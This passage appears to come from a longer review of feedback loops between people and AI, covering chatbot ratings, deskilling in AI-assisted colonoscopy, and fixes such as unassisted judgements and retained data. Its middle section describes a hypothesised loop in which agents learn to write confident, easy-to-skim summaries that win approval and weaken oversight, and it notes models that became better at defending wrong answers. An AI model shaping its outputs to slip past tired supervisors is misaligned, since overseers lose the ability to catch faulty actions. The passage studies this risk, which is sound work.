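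In the few conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who had acted on the chatbot's advice or wording against their own values gave low ones and often expressed regret, such as "it wasn't me". People can't mark a chatbot down for a harm they haven't noticed, so ratings are least useful against false beliefs that users still hold.

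A feedback loop would also require training on human preferences to make such replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a standard reward model and 360 prompts written to invite risky replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the reward model to select among them. Selection neither reduced the share of risky replies nor increased it much. The experiment gives little evidence that training makes the problem worse, but suggests that training wouldn't correct it either.

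Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

A mediator who works with AI may also get worse at the task itself. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into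 cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones.

The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or detection may have changed with the season.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

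| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six with over 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly from before to after. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain almost disappears in an analysis that accounts for differences between individual doctors, because three of them did very few examinations in the last phase.

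The Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians never relied much on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The trial could also have missed a modest loss, and growing experience during it may have hidden one.

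AI might help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) concludes that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a broader claim about people who supervise AI agents, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises, yet she still has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Their argument has four steps:

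1. People who supervise agents do less of the underlying work, so their skill and attention decline.
2. They approve more actions without scrutiny and rely on cues such as a fluent explanation.
3. Developers treat these approvals as signs of success and use them in training.
4. The agents learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which weakens oversight further.

Mitchell and colleagues review existing research and present no new data. The first two steps have some support, though much of it is indirect. The review cites developers who find supervision mind-numbing, a study in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay isn't supervision, and reduced connectivity doesn't show that someone would miss a dangerous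 command. The decline in refusals during Anthropic's test could be temporary tiredness.

The last two steps are an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as "potential". Suppose a supervisor catches 60% of faulty plans when the agent explains them in full, but only 20% when it gives a short, confident summary. The supervisor then approves 40% of the faulty plans explained in full and 80% of those summarised, so training on approvals favours summaries. This is plausible because models in earlier experiments on learning from ratings became better at defending wrong answers. But Mitchell and colleagues present no case in which a decline in supervisors' attention has changed a retrained agent.

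They suggest looking for such a change by checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its supervisor shows signs of fatigue. A correlation would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show which caused the other.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine assess the pages it returns, whereas people using an agent have to decide whether to authorise actions while it is still working. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn how far to trust them. The Norwegian trial gives some support to the objection, but it tested a tool that only marks spots on a screen.

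Another objection is that developers increasingly replace human feedback with AI feedback, so careless approvals may have less effect on training. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a further reason for concern, because it makes human feedback a less reliable source of correction.

### Breaking the loop

Returning to the marking program with *s* at 0.7, suppose the school replaces some of the marks used to train each new version. The new marks could come from teachers who have never used the program and still have the original 2-mark bias. Alternatively, the school could use marks that it knows to be correct. The average bias in the training marks would then settle at these levels:

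| Share of marks replaced | With marks from unassisted teachers | With correct marks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No limit | No limit |
| 10% | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 0.6 |

**Judgements made without the AI** can stop bias from growing without limit, but they can't bring it below its original level. They also have to come from people whose standards haven't already shifted. Participants in the faces experiment answered before seeing the AI's answer and still drifted, so having a mediator judge first doesn't remove what she learned from earlier cases. People who haven't worked with the system, or who have had a long break from it, would be safer, though how long a break they need is unknown.

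**Outside evidence** can correct the original bias as well. When Glickman and Sharot trained their network on correct answers, it was right 96% of the time and had a bias of only 1 point. In the dots task, people's own average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate program. In colonoscopy, a laboratory can examine the tissue a doctor removes, but this doesn't reveal growths that both the doctor and the AI missed.

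Fact-checking serves the same purpose for opinions about facts. Qiu and colleagues name it as a force against lock-in, along with AI abilities that don't come from human data, but they leave open how strong these forces are. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues would accept approvals as part of training only if somebody audits the approvals against an independent measure of how well people are supervising. A laboratory can't settle a dispute about values, so the school's best option for such disputes may be unassisted judgements from many different people.

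**Retained human data** means judgements or writing from before the loop began, which the system can't have influenced. Most evidence on keeping it concerns "model collapse", in which models get worse as developers train each generation on the output of the last. Li and colleagues summarise several studies. In one, a small language model predicted text better when developers kept 10% of the original data. In others, errors stayed within limits when developers kept all earlier data and added new data to it, but training on fixed-size samples from that growing collection could still make models worse.

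These studies measured the quality of models' output, so they don't show how well old data would stop a human bias from growing. Old data also preserves the mistakes and values of its time. Marks from ten years ago would protect the school from the program's influence, but they would still favour long essays and might reward a writing style that teachers no longer want.

**Practice without assistance** is meant to preserve the mediator's skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, but they don't test how much practice is enough. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell while they were still examining some patients without AI, which suggests that mixing assisted and unassisted work may not be enough. The Norwegian doctors worked entirely without AI in the last phase and showed no clear loss, so longer unassisted periods may work better. A direct test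 would randomly assign doctors to different amounts of unassisted work and compare how many growths they find without AI.
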